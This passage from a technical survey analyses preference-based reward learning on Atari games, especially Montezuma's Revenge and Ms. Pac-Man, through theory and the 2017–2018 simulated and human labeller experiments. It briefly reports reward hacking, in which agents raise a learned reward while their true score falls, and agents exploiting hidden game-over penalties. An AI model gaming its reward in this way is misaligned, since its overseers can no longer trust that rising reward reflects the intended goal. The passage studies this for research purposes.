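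The method also works only for small differences. By the formula, a person picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons at a difference of 10, and about once in 60,000 at a difference of 11. Telling these apart would take tens of thousands of labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify this as the reason earlier guarantees for language models required a number of samples that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. They avoid the exponential growth by regularly updating the model that supplies the other answer in each comparison, so that a new answer competes with a fairly good one and the outcome is uncertain enough to be informative. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes a line of work that avoids the problem by optimising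 how often the model wins comparisons instead of the reward itself. For a game, the lesson would be to compare recent clips with each other, because almost all of them would beat clips of the agent's first attempts.

A simulated labeller that always picks the clip with the higher score makes no mistakes, so the reward model can't infer the sizes of rewards from how often the labeller errs. It can still learn them from clips that contain several events. In Ms. Pac-Man, a clip with one power pill beats a clip with four dots and loses to a clip with six, so the pill must be worth between four and six dots. This method fails for large rewards such as a 1,600-point ghost, which is worth 160 dots, because a two-second clip can't contain that many.

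In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the sizes of the rewards hardly matter. The agent earns points only for taking the key (100) and opening the door (300), and it needs the key to open the door. A reward model that got the ratio between these rewards wrong would therefore still lead the agent along the right route. Rare rewards are mainly a problem in Montezuma's Revenge, while hidden reward sizes are mainly a problem in Ms. Pac-Man.

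Neither problem comes from discrete actions, because these calculations don't depend on the number of actions. A robot arm rewarded only when the object drops into the hole would produce as many ties as a game with an equally rare reward.

### What discrete actions change

Discrete actions do change the algorithm that trains the agent. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind PEBBLE and its successors, trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value, because no program can list every possible torque and pick the best. With only 18 joystick moves, a value-based algorithm such as DQN can compare them all, so it needs no separate policy network. Its network takes in the screen and estimates the future reward of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. To explore, the agent sometimes takes a random action, which it did ten percent of the time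 at first and one percent later on in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments.

The preference formula stays the same for discrete actions because it uses only the predicted rewards. Christiano and colleagues had used it with other algorithms, and Ibarz and colleagues used it unchanged with a descendant of DQN. They also left actions out of the reward model's input because including them did not improve performance.

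Christiano and colleagues avoided value-based algorithms because the learned reward keeps changing during training, and they expected policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, to cope better. Ibarz and colleagues solved the problem by storing past play without rewards. Each time the agent draws a batch of old moments to learn from, the current reward model calculates their rewards. With their settings, the reward model makes about 800,000 predictions between updates. Recalculating the rewards for their whole store of a million moments after each update, as PEBBLE would, takes a million predictions.

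A discrete world may even make comparisons easier. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) used preferences to train a world model. The labeller, a program that knew the true outcome, compared two predicted continuations and picked the more realistic one. *RENEW* kept the Bradley-Terry formula but replaced the sum of rewards with the log probability that the world model assigns to each continuation.

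Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested learning dynamics from preferences on grid puzzles, such as mazes and sliding tiles, and on two simple physics tasks. They say continuous dynamics are harder to learn this way because two predictions in the physics tasks tend to be close together, which makes the comparison nearly a tie. In a puzzle, two different predictions often put a piece on different squares, so one is plainly better.

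The test results partly match the calculation. On a small sliding-tile puzzle, focusing questions on places where several world models made different predictions roughly halved the final error. On both physics tasks, with two predictions to choose from, picking places at random worked better. On the physics tasks, as on the puzzle, world models trained from scratch on preferences still came close to those trained directly on the correct outcomes.

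The puzzles and the physics tasks both have discrete actions, with three in each physics task, and differ in what those actions lead to, so RENEW is not evidence about discrete actions. It also doesn't use a reward model, and it needs many labels. The puzzles took about a million labels to match what the same kind of network learned from 1,000 recorded moves.

In an Atari game such as Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is either eaten or not, so a difference of one dot is clear, but discrete scores also allow exact ties. A simulated robot's reward changes slightly with every movement, so two clips almost never have exactly the same total. A simulated labeller can therefore rank nearly every pair of robot clips, although many of the differences are too small to matter. In a game with discrete scores, it can rank only the pairs in which one clip earned more points, and there are few such pairs if points are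 rare.

### What theory proves about the cost

The arithmetic above assumes the usual training loop. Theorists have asked what better algorithms could achieve, and some of their answers are encouraging.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning from preferences is only slightly harder than learning from rewards. Their method places an interface between the labeller and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the labeller's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a piece of play, the interface checks whether these candidates give roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without asking the labeller. If they don't, the labeller compares that play several times with one fixed reference run, and the interface discards the candidates that no longer fit.

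With this interface, the agent needs no more experience than the original algorithm would with true rewards. The number of labels depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurately the algorithm must estimate it, and does not grow with the amount of play. This helps only moderately in Montezuma's Revenge, because the original algorithm still has to find the key, and the guarantee depends on how well that algorithm explores.

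Another problem is that the number of labels grows with $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. For the Bradley-Terry curve, this slope can shrink exponentially as runs get longer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture that a finer analysis would reduce the problem.

A related question is what happens when feedback covers only a whole run, with no reward for the individual steps. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that needs a number of runs of the order of

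$$\frac{C\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of decisions in a run and $\varepsilon$ is how far the result may fall short of the best policy. $C$ measures how hard it is for one fixed mixture of play to cover all the situations that different policies would reach. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and the complexity of the functions the algorithm has to learn. The cost is about $H$ times that of a comparable algorithm that sees every reward, and the same guarantee holds for comparisons between runs.

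But the same paper proves that the gap can be very large. It constructs problems with only two decisions, described by $d$ numbers, in which the number of runs an agent needs is proportional to $d^2$ if it sees the reward at each step, but grows exponentially with $d$ if it sees only the total.

Chen, Jia and colleagues also consider an algorithm that first fits a reward model to its data and then explores according to that model. In the worst case, a mistaken model keeps the agent in places where it gathers no useful data, and the agent never learns the task, however long it runs. Their own algorithm chooses the reward and value estimates together, favouring optimistic combinations that still fit the data. The loop of Christiano and colleagues, like the first algorithm, fits the reward model separately. An agent in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge with an uninformed reward model is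 in much the same position as the agent in the worst case, though the theorem doesn't prove that the loop must fail on this game.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. With a single label for each run, the number of recordings has to grow as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, while the known minimum with a reward for every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For runs of $H = 25$ decisions, the extra factor is 25. This factor comes from compressing many rewards into one label, not from a large choice of actions or an unpredictable world, since their hardest case has two actions and no randomness. An algorithm that learns from comparisons can match the $H^4$ rate, apart from constants that depend on the preference formula.

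Their most pessimistic result is that when a run counts as a success only if every stage succeeds, the number of recordings may have to grow as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of stages. For example, if each stage offers two choices and the recorded player chose at random, only one run in $2^H$ gets every stage right, and all the others receive the same label. With 20 stages, under this bound, learning a reasonably good policy takes at least 262,000 recordings.

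Reaching the key in Montezuma's Revenge resembles such a task, since one bad jump ruins the attempt. It is easier in practice because many routes work and the screen shows how far the character got. The theorem also covers only labels for whole runs, so it doesn't apply when a labeller judges separate stages, such as reaching the rope or the lower ladder. A person can list this game's stages in one sentence.

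### The two losses in the 2023 paper

Verma and colleagues added two terms to the cross-entropy loss, both of which rest on assumptions about what ordinary play looks like. They tested the terms only on robot tasks, so the conclusions below about games come from analyzing the formulas, not from experiments.

The triplet loss gives unlabelled play an influence on the reward model. For an unlabelled clip $\tau$, and a labelled pair in which the labeller preferred $\tau_g$ to $\tau_b$, it is

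$$\max\big(0,\; D(\tau,\tau_g)-D(\tau,\tau_b)+m\big).$$

Here $D$ measures the moment-by-moment difference between two clips' predicted rewards, and $m$ is a fixed margin. The loss moves each unlabelled clip's rewards towards those of the preferred clip and away from those of the rejected one, because Verma and colleagues assume that the person would have preferred any clip they weren't asked about. They call this choice "paternalistic" and the assumption optimistic.

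The assumption may do little harm for a robot that is steadily learning to walk, but most play in Montezuma's Revenge achieves nothing. Suppose the explorer takes the key at the twelfth moment of the preferred clip, and the reward model predicts a reward of 1 at that moment and 0 at every other. It predicts 0 throughout the rejected clip. It also predicts 0 throughout an unlabelled clip of the explorer standing on the ledge, which is correct, but the loss treats this as an error. Training can reduce the loss by raising the predicted reward for standing on the ledge or lowering it for the key, and either change makes the reward model worse.

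Comparing clips moment by moment can also make a successful clip look more like a failure than like another success. If the explorer in an unlabelled clip collects the key at the fifth moment instead of the twelfth, the clip's rewards differ from the preferred clip's at two moments and from the rejected clip's at only one. The problem is much smaller for walking, where a good gait earns a similar reward at every step.

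The triplet loss also needs pairs in which one clip won. If all 500 opening labels are ties, there are no such pairs, and unlabelled play can't supply the missing information. Ibarz and colleagues tried using unlabelled Atari screens in a different way, with an established image-recognition technique. It brought little improvement and made training less stable. They could not tell whether the technique was unsuited to Atari's graphics or whether such methods generally work poorly for learned rewards.

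The action-distance loss concerns the reward model's internal description of each state, a list of numbers that the final layer of the network turns into a reward. Write $e(s)$ for this list. For two moments $i$ and $j$ of the same recording, with $j$ later than $i$, the loss is

$$\big(\lVert e(s_i)-e(s_j)\rVert^2-(j-i)\big)^2.$$

The method trains the network to place two states close together if the agent gets from one to the other in few actions. Verma and colleagues use only the most recent recordings, so that the distances reflect the agent's current behaviour.

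A distance of this kind is the same in both directions, but the number of decisions a journey takes in a game often isn't. The explorer might need 65 decisions to get from the starting ledge to a spot near the key, but if he then touches the skull, he could be back at the start within five. When the recording continues after a lost life, the network learns from both journeys and has to fit distances of 65 and 5 to the same two places. If both journeys are equally common, the loss is lowest at 35, which is off by 30 decisions in each direction.

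Some changes cannot be undone, such as using a key on the wrong door. The states just before and just after this mistake are one action apart, so the loss places them close together, even though the player can finish the level from the first and perhaps not from the second. A reward model can still give them different rewards, but the loss makes this harder. The same is true of any event that changes the situation in a single step, including picking up the key.

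Robots also face irreversible events, such as falling over or knocking an object out of reach. The action-distance loss improved on PEBBLE in both of Verma and colleagues' tasks even without the triplet loss, so a flawed distance can evidently still be useful. The flaws may matter more in Montezuma's Revenge, where most of the important events are irreversible.

Finally, Verma and colleagues expect ties to become infrequent after a few updates of the reward model. Their rule for the simulated labeller doesn't cover equal scores, though they plan to study ties later. The expectation is reasonable for their robot tasks, but with the illustrative $q$ of 0.00025, more than 99.9 percent of pairs would be ties, and the first few updates would not change that. A program that only checked whether the second clip had scored more would record all these ties as wins for the first clip. Labelling them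 as half a vote for each clip, as Christiano and colleagues did, would avoid these false preferences but would not supply the missing information.

Ms. Pac-Man should cause fewer of these difficulties. Much of its unlabelled play includes eating dots, so ties are less common and the assumption behind the triplet loss is wrong less often. The action-distance loss would still have to handle lost lives and dots that don't come back during a level. The two losses are more likely to carry over to Ms. Pac-Man than to Montezuma's Revenge.

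## Atari experiments with simulated labellers

In 2017 and 2018, two teams with three researchers in common ran the full training loop on Atari games, with a simulated labeller answering comparisons while the agent learned. The agents are old, but these studies are still the most direct evidence on combining discrete actions with pixel input. The 2018 study also included Montezuma's Revenge, so it tests the calculations about rare rewards on the game itself.

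### Seven games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues used the seven games from the first DQN paper. BeamRider, Seaquest and Space Invaders are shooting games, Pong and Breakout involve hitting a ball, and Enduro is a car-racing game. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour while avoiding enemies.

The researchers wanted the agent to learn the goal only from comparisons, so they removed other clues. They painted over the score, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, and the speedometer in Enduro. The agent also received no signal when it lost a life or a game ended, because a signal showing which mistakes stop play would have given away something about the goal. The emulator still started a new game each time, but the agent treated them all as one endless game. Except in Pong, the simulated labeller instead counted a penalty for the end of a game, which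 the agent had to learn from comparisons.

Each run lasted 50 million decisions and began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained agent. Each clip covered 25 decisions, or 1.7 seconds. The reward model trained on these comparisons before the agent began training, because an agent that follows an untrained reward model may settle permanently into a bad policy. After that, labels arrived less and less often. The program kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so that comparisons of clumsy early play did not outweigh newer ones. Each reported learning curve for simulated labels is an average of three runs.

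With only 3,300 labels, the agent matched or came close to ordinary training on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, it learned more slowly but eventually came close. It never matched ordinary training in Breakout or Space Invaders, although it often passed the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

The algorithm did poorly on Enduro for a different reason. Players earn points by passing other cars, and an agent that steers at random rarely passes one. The algorithm struggled even when trained on the true score, and it did no better with simulated labels based on that score. Human labellers avoided this problem by favouring any progress towards passing a car.

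The good results show that the method can work with discrete actions and pixel input. They are weaker evidence that it can learn the sizes of rewards, because Christiano and colleagues clipped every Atari reward to between −1 and 1, a common practice at the time. The agent trained on the true score therefore mostly learned whether something was good or bad, and not how good. With clipping, a 1,600-point ghost in Ms. Pac-Man would count the same as a 10-point dot. An agent trained on comparisons could match ordinary training without learning that some events were worth far more than others.

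The researchers also trained the reward model on each clip's total reward instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. On Atari, where rewards were clipped, the two kinds of feedback gave quite different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

### Nine games and a demonstrator in 2018

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games, dropping Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added three that are hard to explore: Montezuma's Revenge; Private Eye, in which a detective searches a city; and Hero, in which the player blasts through the walls of a mine to rescue people. The agent could use all 18 joystick actions. The researchers again hid the score and the ends of games.

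An expert game tester provided the demonstrations. The five for Montezuma's Revenge are full games with scores between 32,300 and 34,900. Together they contain 17,949 decisions, or about 20 minutes of play.

The agent used an algorithm called deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), a descendant of DQN. DQfD keeps the demonstrations in its memory permanently and trains the network to value the demonstrator's action above every other action by a fixed margin. The researchers compared four set-ups:

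- **Demonstrations alone.** The agent imitates the recordings and gets no labels.
- **Preferences alone.** The agent learns as in 2017, but with a version of DQN as its algorithm.
- **Both.** The agent first imitates the recordings, then plays and learns from comparisons of its own clips.
- **Both, with automatic labels.** The program also pairs clips of the agent's early play with random clips from the demonstrations, and records the demonstration as better each time.

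The full schedule had 6,800 labels. The labeller compared 500 pairs before the main training began and the other 6,300 during it, at a rate that fell to about one eleventh of its starting value by the end. Shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. These counts exclude the automatic labels, of which the full schedule had 1,000. Each set-up ran three times on each game, for 50 million decisions.

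The table gives approximate average scores with the full schedule, next to the scores of DQfD trained on demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Preferences alone | Preferences, demonstrations and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Private Eye | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
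| Hero | No gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 100 | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 11 | −8 |

The comparison with the true score puts the learned reward at a disadvantage, because the 6,800 labels covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million decisions, less than one percent, while the agent trained on the true score saw it at every step. Ibarz and colleagues report that DQfD would do very poorly if it saw the true score only one percent of the time, but they don't give figures.

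Adding about 1,000 preference comparisons to demonstrations was enough to improve on imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. Demonstrations made a large difference in four games: the three chosen for their difficulty, and Q\*bert, where an agent with demonstrations and the shortest label schedule outperformed one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. They made little difference in most of the other games, and they hurt performance in Enduro because the demonstrator was worse than the agent.

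The two studies also allow a rough comparison of algorithms, because the 2017 agents used a policy-gradient algorithm and the 2018 agents used a value-based one. With preferences alone, the value-based agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the policy-gradient agent scored zero. It scored lower than the policy-gradient agent in BeamRider (3,000 against 10,000) and Q\*bert (5,800 against 13,000), and about the same in Pong. Both algorithms can learn from comparisons, but which one works better depends on the game.

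Small differences in these scores mean little because each average comes from three runs. In Q\*bert, the value-based agent trained on preferences alone scored 7,800 with 3,400 labels but 5,800 with 6,800 labels. If the extra labels made the reward clearer, the lower score is hard to explain unless something else in the training was unstable.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge needed the demonstrations

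An untrained agent in Montezuma's Revenge falls off ledges and runs into the skull, and neither event changes the score. The simulated labeller therefore rates most pairs of clips as ties, so the learned reward does not guide the agent, and its next clips look like its first ones.

Ibarz and colleagues used the average entropy of the labels to measure how common ties were. A tie has an entropy of 0.693 and a clear preference has zero, so dividing the average by 0.693 gives the share of ties. They plotted the average entropy for each game without stating percentages, and described the share of ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye as high.

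Some pairs of clips produce a preference even when the agent never scores. The labeller penalises the end of a game, so it ranks a clip in which Panama Joe loses his last life below one in which he stands still. These labels are correct, but they teach the agent only to avoid losing, which it can do by staying on the first ledge.

The comparisons may not be to blame for these results, since the same kind of agent also fails when it learns from the true score. The value-based agent of 2018 combined three improvements to DQN. *Go-Explore* (2019) lists true-score results in Montezuma's Revenge of 42, 22 and 13 points for agents with each of these improvements. The policy-gradient algorithm used in the 2017 experiments scored 67. Picking up the key is worth 100 points, so these agents collected less than one key per game on average.

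An agent that first imitates 20 minutes of expert demonstrations doesn't start from random moves, so some of its first clips can contain events that earn points. This gives the labeller differences to judge in the first 500 comparisons. The demonstrations also stay in the agent's memory for the rest of the run, so it keeps training on successful play even when its own attempts go badly.

The automatic labels distinguish between clips that a labeller looking only at the score would rate as equal. The program records the demonstration clip as better even if neither clip earned points, so a clip of the expert halfway down a ladder is preferred to one of the agent wandering about. The reward model learns that places along the expert's route are good, which helps guide the agent from one key to the next. These labels improved results in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero. They worsened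 results in Breakout, where the demonstrator never used the best strategy, tunnelling through the wall and letting the ball bounce around behind it.

The agent didn't need many demonstrations. A fifth of the full set, typically a single game, improved the scores significantly, and half the set did about as well as all of it. At 750 labels an hour, a person would take about nine hours to complete the full schedule of labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, that much labelling achieved nothing without demonstrations, but 20 minutes of recorded play made it useful. Across all the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

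This makes it harder to count the score of 3,000 as a success for preference-based reward learning. The agent beat imitation alone, so the comparisons contributed something. But the route came from recordings by an expert who could already solve the game, and part of the reward model's training data came from assuming that the expert is always right.

The learned reward explains little of the gap between the agent and the demonstrator. The agent scored about 30,000 points below the demonstrator, and DQfD with the true score was still about 28,600 below, so roughly 95 percent of the gap remained even with a perfect reward. The learned reward accounts for at most the drop from 4,640 to 3,000, and some of that drop occurred because the labels covered so few moments.

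### Private Eye, Hero and Seaquest

Rewards are also rare in Private Eye, where the agent trained on a learned reward scored 52,000 and the agent trained on the true score scored 42,500. The automatic labels were essential. Without them, adding preferences to the demonstrations made the agent much worse than plain imitation, which is hard to beat in this game even for an agent that sees the score. Training on a reward model that favours whatever the expert did is close to imitation, which worked well in Private Eye.

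In Hero, DQfD reached 106,000 points when trained with the true score and 35,000 with the learned reward. Both agents started from demonstrations, but only the one trained with the true score beat the demonstrator's 71,023.

Seaquest had the worst result of the nine games, although its rewards are frequent. The player commands a submarine that shoots fish and enemy submarines, collects divers, and has to surface before the air runs out. The agent scored 500 with the learned reward and 12,400 with the true score. It never learned to surface, which Ibarz and colleagues attribute to the way they hid the ends of games. An agent that runs out of air receives a small penalty and immediately starts a new game, and the extra shots it can take by not surfacing bring more reward than the penalty removes. The comparisons also did not show how much more the player earns for bringing a full load of divers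 to the surface than for shooting a fish.

One cause lies in the experimental set-up, and the other is that reward sizes are hidden. Neither is related to rare rewards or discrete actions. An agent can learn the wrong priorities even in a game where almost every clip contains points.

### How well the reward models fitted

An agent can fail because the reward model is wrong or because the agent cannot collect the reward the model predicts. To tell these causes apart, Ibarz and colleagues compared the predicted reward with the true score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 decisions. With simulated labels, the two generally rose and fell together, especially over the longer stretches. This was also true in Montezuma's Revenge for the most successful of the runs with demonstrations and automatic labels. A reward model can therefore learn this game's score from comparisons if the clips include some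 in which points are earned.

The training loss was a poor guide by comparison. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it stayed close to the minimum that ties impose, as expected when most labels are ties. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, yet the agent drove well. Points in Enduro build up continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point. The simulated labeller records a preference between them that means almost nothing. The reward model ignored many of these small differences and learned the events that mattered, such as crashes.

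To test the effect of labelling errors, the researchers made the simulated labeller give wrong answers at various rates, in runs with demonstrations but without automatic labels. Error rates of five to ten percent, which they had observed in people, made little difference in most games but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. This agrees with the calculation for rare rewards, in which false preferences can outnumber the few true ones.

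With noisy labels, the agent's score sometimes dropped as its predicted reward rose. This reward hacking was temporary because clips of the new behaviour soon reached the labeller. Lasting cases appeared only when the researchers froze the reward model.

### Remedies that failed

Ibarz and colleagues list ideas that brought no real improvement. The list is useful because several are obvious things to try on Montezuma's Revenge.

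One variation gave the reward model the agent's actions as well as the screens, but this didn't help. The form of the actions could affect the reward model only through this input, so the result is some evidence that the reward model doesn't need special treatment for discrete actions.

Selecting pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, as the 2017 team had done, was no better than choosing at random and slowed the updates. Asking for comparisons between two demonstration clips, to cover more of the game, did not change performance either.

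The policy and the reward model both have to learn to interpret the same screens, so the researchers tried to avoid duplicating that learning. Sharing parts of the network between them, or copying parts from one to the other, made training unstable. Starting the reward model with layers trained on photographs slightly reduced the number of labels needed in a few games. Using unlabelled screens also helped little.

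For the agent, they tried algorithms that predict the distribution of future rewards instead of the average, hoping these would be less sensitive to the scale of the learned reward. These algorithms didn't train stably. They also tried gradually removing the pressure to imitate the demonstrator. This helped in Enduro, as intended, but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agents still needed the demonstrations even late in training.

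The agent's dependence on demonstrations made it sensitive to small visual differences. At one point the black patch over the score was accidentally placed slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own screens, which reduced scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The researchers added noise to make the agent more robust, but that made it significantly worse. Anyone who repeats the experiment with recordings from another source would have to match the images very carefully.

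None of these remedies made the agent explore in a new way. Both studies relied on simple randomness in the choice of actions, and neither added a bonus for unfamiliar screens or anything else that would lead an agent without demonstrations towards the key. The 2018 result is strong evidence that comparisons don't solve the exploration problem by themselves, but it leaves open what they could do for an agent that explores well.

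### The limits of a labeller that reads the score

Failures are easier to explain with a simulated labeller because its answers contain no errors unless the researchers add them. Without added errors, a bad result must come from too few informative labels, the reward model or the agent.

The choice of labelling rule matters a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge. A program that compares clips only by the points earned in them cannot distinguish an explorer on the starting ledge from one at the foot of the last ladder before the key. *RIME* (2024), a study of noisy preferences, describes a variant that skips a pair if both clips earned little. On this game it would skip nearly all the early pairs, which would save labels but add no information.

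Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a labeller that also considers where a clip ends. To each clip's own reward, it adds an estimate of the future reward from the clip's last moment:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}, \qquad V = R + \gamma^{L-1}\hat{Q}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward earned before the last moment of the clip, with later rewards counting slightly less. The clip has $L$ moments, and $\hat{Q}$ is the estimated future reward. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of that future reward. When the task is to reach a destination, such a labeller prefers the clip in which the agent is moving closer to it, even if the average distance is the same in both clips.

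Whether this reduces ties depends on which policy the labeller imagines the agent following next. Assmus and colleagues use the expected future of the agent's own recent policy, arguing that a person watching can judge it. For an agent that almost never reaches the key, this expectation is close to zero nearly everywhere in the first room, so the answers would be nearly random. A labeller who imagined an expert taking over from the last moment would see a large difference between the ledge and the ladder. Assmus and colleagues object to an earlier model based on the best possible policy because a person may not know what that policy is, but most people could work it out in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

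Learning from preferences alone failed on Montezuma's Revenge when the simulated labels followed the game's score. A different set of comparisons might still lead an agent to the key.

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compares simulated labels with human ones on three simulated robot tasks (standing, walking and running). Simulated labels were a good substitute for a crowd of people under some circumstances, and agents could perform similarly even where the two sets of labels often disagreed. These tasks lack the long stretches without reward that make Montezuma's Revenge so sensitive to a few wrong labels, so these results may not apply to that game.

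### Ms. Pac-Man and the games most like it

Neither study included Ms. Pac-Man. The closest game is probably Q\*bert, where the player also moves around a small board, collects frequent small rewards and avoids enemies. Agents learned Q\*bert from preferences alone, and in the 2017 study they eventually performed nearly as well as agents trained in the ordinary way. An agent could very likely learn from preferences to collect the dots in Ms. Pac-Man too.

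In Seaquest, comparisons of 1.7-second clips were a poor way to convey the value of filling the submarine with divers before surfacing, which means giving up small, immediate rewards for a much larger one later. The same problem might arise in Ms. Pac-Man, where saving a power pill until several ghosts are close involves the same trade-off. Hiding the ends of games could cause a similar problem. A new game of Ms. Pac-Man starts with a full maze, so an agent that has eaten the easy dots might lose little by letting the ghosts catch it. Whether it would do so depends on the size of the penalty, and a researcher could easily check this before collecting any labels.

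### Replications and newer work

The 2017 method has at least one independent reproduction, which its programmer published as *learning from human preferences*. The programmer first trained one agent to move a dot to the middle of the screen and then another to play Pong, both from simulated preferences. A third agent learned from human preferences to keep level with other cars in Enduro. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes the project as fun but different from what the programmer had expected. The reproduction confirms that the method works outside the original laboratories, on the game where it had worked best.

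The open-source library imitation includes a tutorial, *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, with working code that could be used for a larger test. The code adds the agent's own estimates of future reward to the learned reward, to encourage moves towards promising situations. The tutorial trains only briefly to save time, so it doesn't provide a benchmark score.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the 2018 experiment with simulated labels and a modern agent. The closest recent work on Atari, *OPRIDE* (2026), reports results on five games, including Pong, Breakout and Seaquest, but uses human labels and fixed recordings of play. Assmus and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots and a language model. They still cite the papers from 2017 and 2018 for the successes of preference learning in game playing.

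Exploration is still a weakness of preference learning generally. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026), in *PB²*, say that existing methods often settle too early on a policy that captures only part of what people prefer. They train a varied population of agents so that the labeller has more kinds of behaviour to compare. If every agent starts from random moves, though, variety alone may not get any of them to the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

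Research on agents that see the true score has moved much further, but exploration bonuses still don't reliably work on Montezuma's Revenge. Hou and colleagues propose a bonus that does work there, but agents using most other bonuses still score nothing. In their own implementation of Never Give Up, an older and more elaborate bonus, the agent had found no reward after 50 million steps.

Lintunen and Machado's agent chooses among 18 basic actions and ten learned skills, so a purely random choice would pick a skill about 36 percent of the time. Random noise in the network often switches the agent between basic actions and skills, which helps it explore. If an agent could learn such skills without seeing the score, its early clips would be far more varied than those of 2018, and perhaps occasionally show it collecting a key. Even a labeller that uses only the score would then have differences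 between clips to judge.

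## Atari experiments with human labellers

A simulated labeller looks up which clip earned more points, whereas a person has to judge which is better from less than two seconds of play. People make mistakes, but they also have an idea of what the player is trying to do, so the reward learned from their labels could be worse or better than the one learned from simulated labels. The Atari experiments of 2017 and 2018 produced examples of both.

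### Five hours of labelling per game

Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to play each game for five minutes before judging any clips, because an unfamiliar game is hard to understand from short clips. The contractors then gave 5,500 labels per game. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing.

On most of the seven games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. Results with 5,500 human labels were often comparable to those with 40 percent fewer simulated labels, or about 3,300. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels did worse because people made errors, contractors working on the same run were inconsistent with each other, and uneven working hours concentrated the labels on narrow parts of the game. Each game had only one human-labelled run, so small differences may be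 due to chance.

The clearest failure was Q\*bert, where the agent never learned to get past the first level. An agent trained on 3,300 simulated labels scored about 5,000 points. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Q\*bert are confusing, since a labeller has to notice which blocks changed colour while watching for enemies. Clips of Ms. Pac-Man could be just as hard to judge because the labeller has four ghosts to follow.

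In Enduro, the agent learned better from human labels than from the program's. The labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car. This is a form of reward shaping, in which intermediate steps earn rewards so that the agent learns faster. The agent also outperformed the same algorithm trained on the true score. But DQN, which learns from the score, did about as well, so the labellers had only made up for the first algorithm's weakness at exploring.

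The researchers also used about 1,300 of their own labels to teach an Enduro agent to keep level with the other cars, a goal the game does not score. The agent managed this for much of the game, though changes in the background confused it.

### Where people did worse in 2018

Ibarz and colleagues used human labellers in the set-up that combined demonstrations with comparisons, without automatic labels. Human labels gave better results than simulated ones in BeamRider, probably because of shaping. They gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Results were similar in the other five games.

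People also labelled new clips less often than the program did, about every six hours, or 1.2 million decisions, rather than every 100,000 decisions. This delay gave the agent more time to repeat bad behaviour before anyone could judge it, though Ibarz and colleagues do not list the delay among the causes of the poor results.

In Breakout and Pong, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then gain from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. The instructions may have contributed to this bias, since the 2017 guide for Breakout lists hitting the ball with the paddle as good play, alongside breaking blocks. Random mistakes are a less likely explanation, since simulated errors at the human rate of five to ten percent did little harm in most games. A shared bias does not average out as more people label, although extra human labels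 did improve the results in Pong.

Montezuma's Revenge is much more sensitive to random mistakes, which explain part of the poor result there. Another part comes from the labellers marking clips with deaths as worse, although losing a life doesn't reduce the score in this game. The 2017 instructions had described any clip that shows a death as "definitely bad", which is sensible in Space Invaders.

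Suppose an attempt to reach the key succeeds once in 20 tries and otherwise ends in death. Under the true score, which gives 100 points for the key, the attempt gains five points on average. If the learned reward penalises a death as heavily as it rewards the key, the same attempt is worth 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 keys on average. The agent should stand still until more than half of its attempts would succeed, but it can't get that good without practice. Ibarz and colleagues found that punishing deaths produced a passive agent.

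The labellers also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This kind of preference had helped in Enduro, but in Montezuma's Revenge it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. They cite earlier work arguing that people are bad at shaping rewards. That seems too general, given the results in Enduro and BeamRider, so something about Montezuma's Revenge must make shaping riskier.

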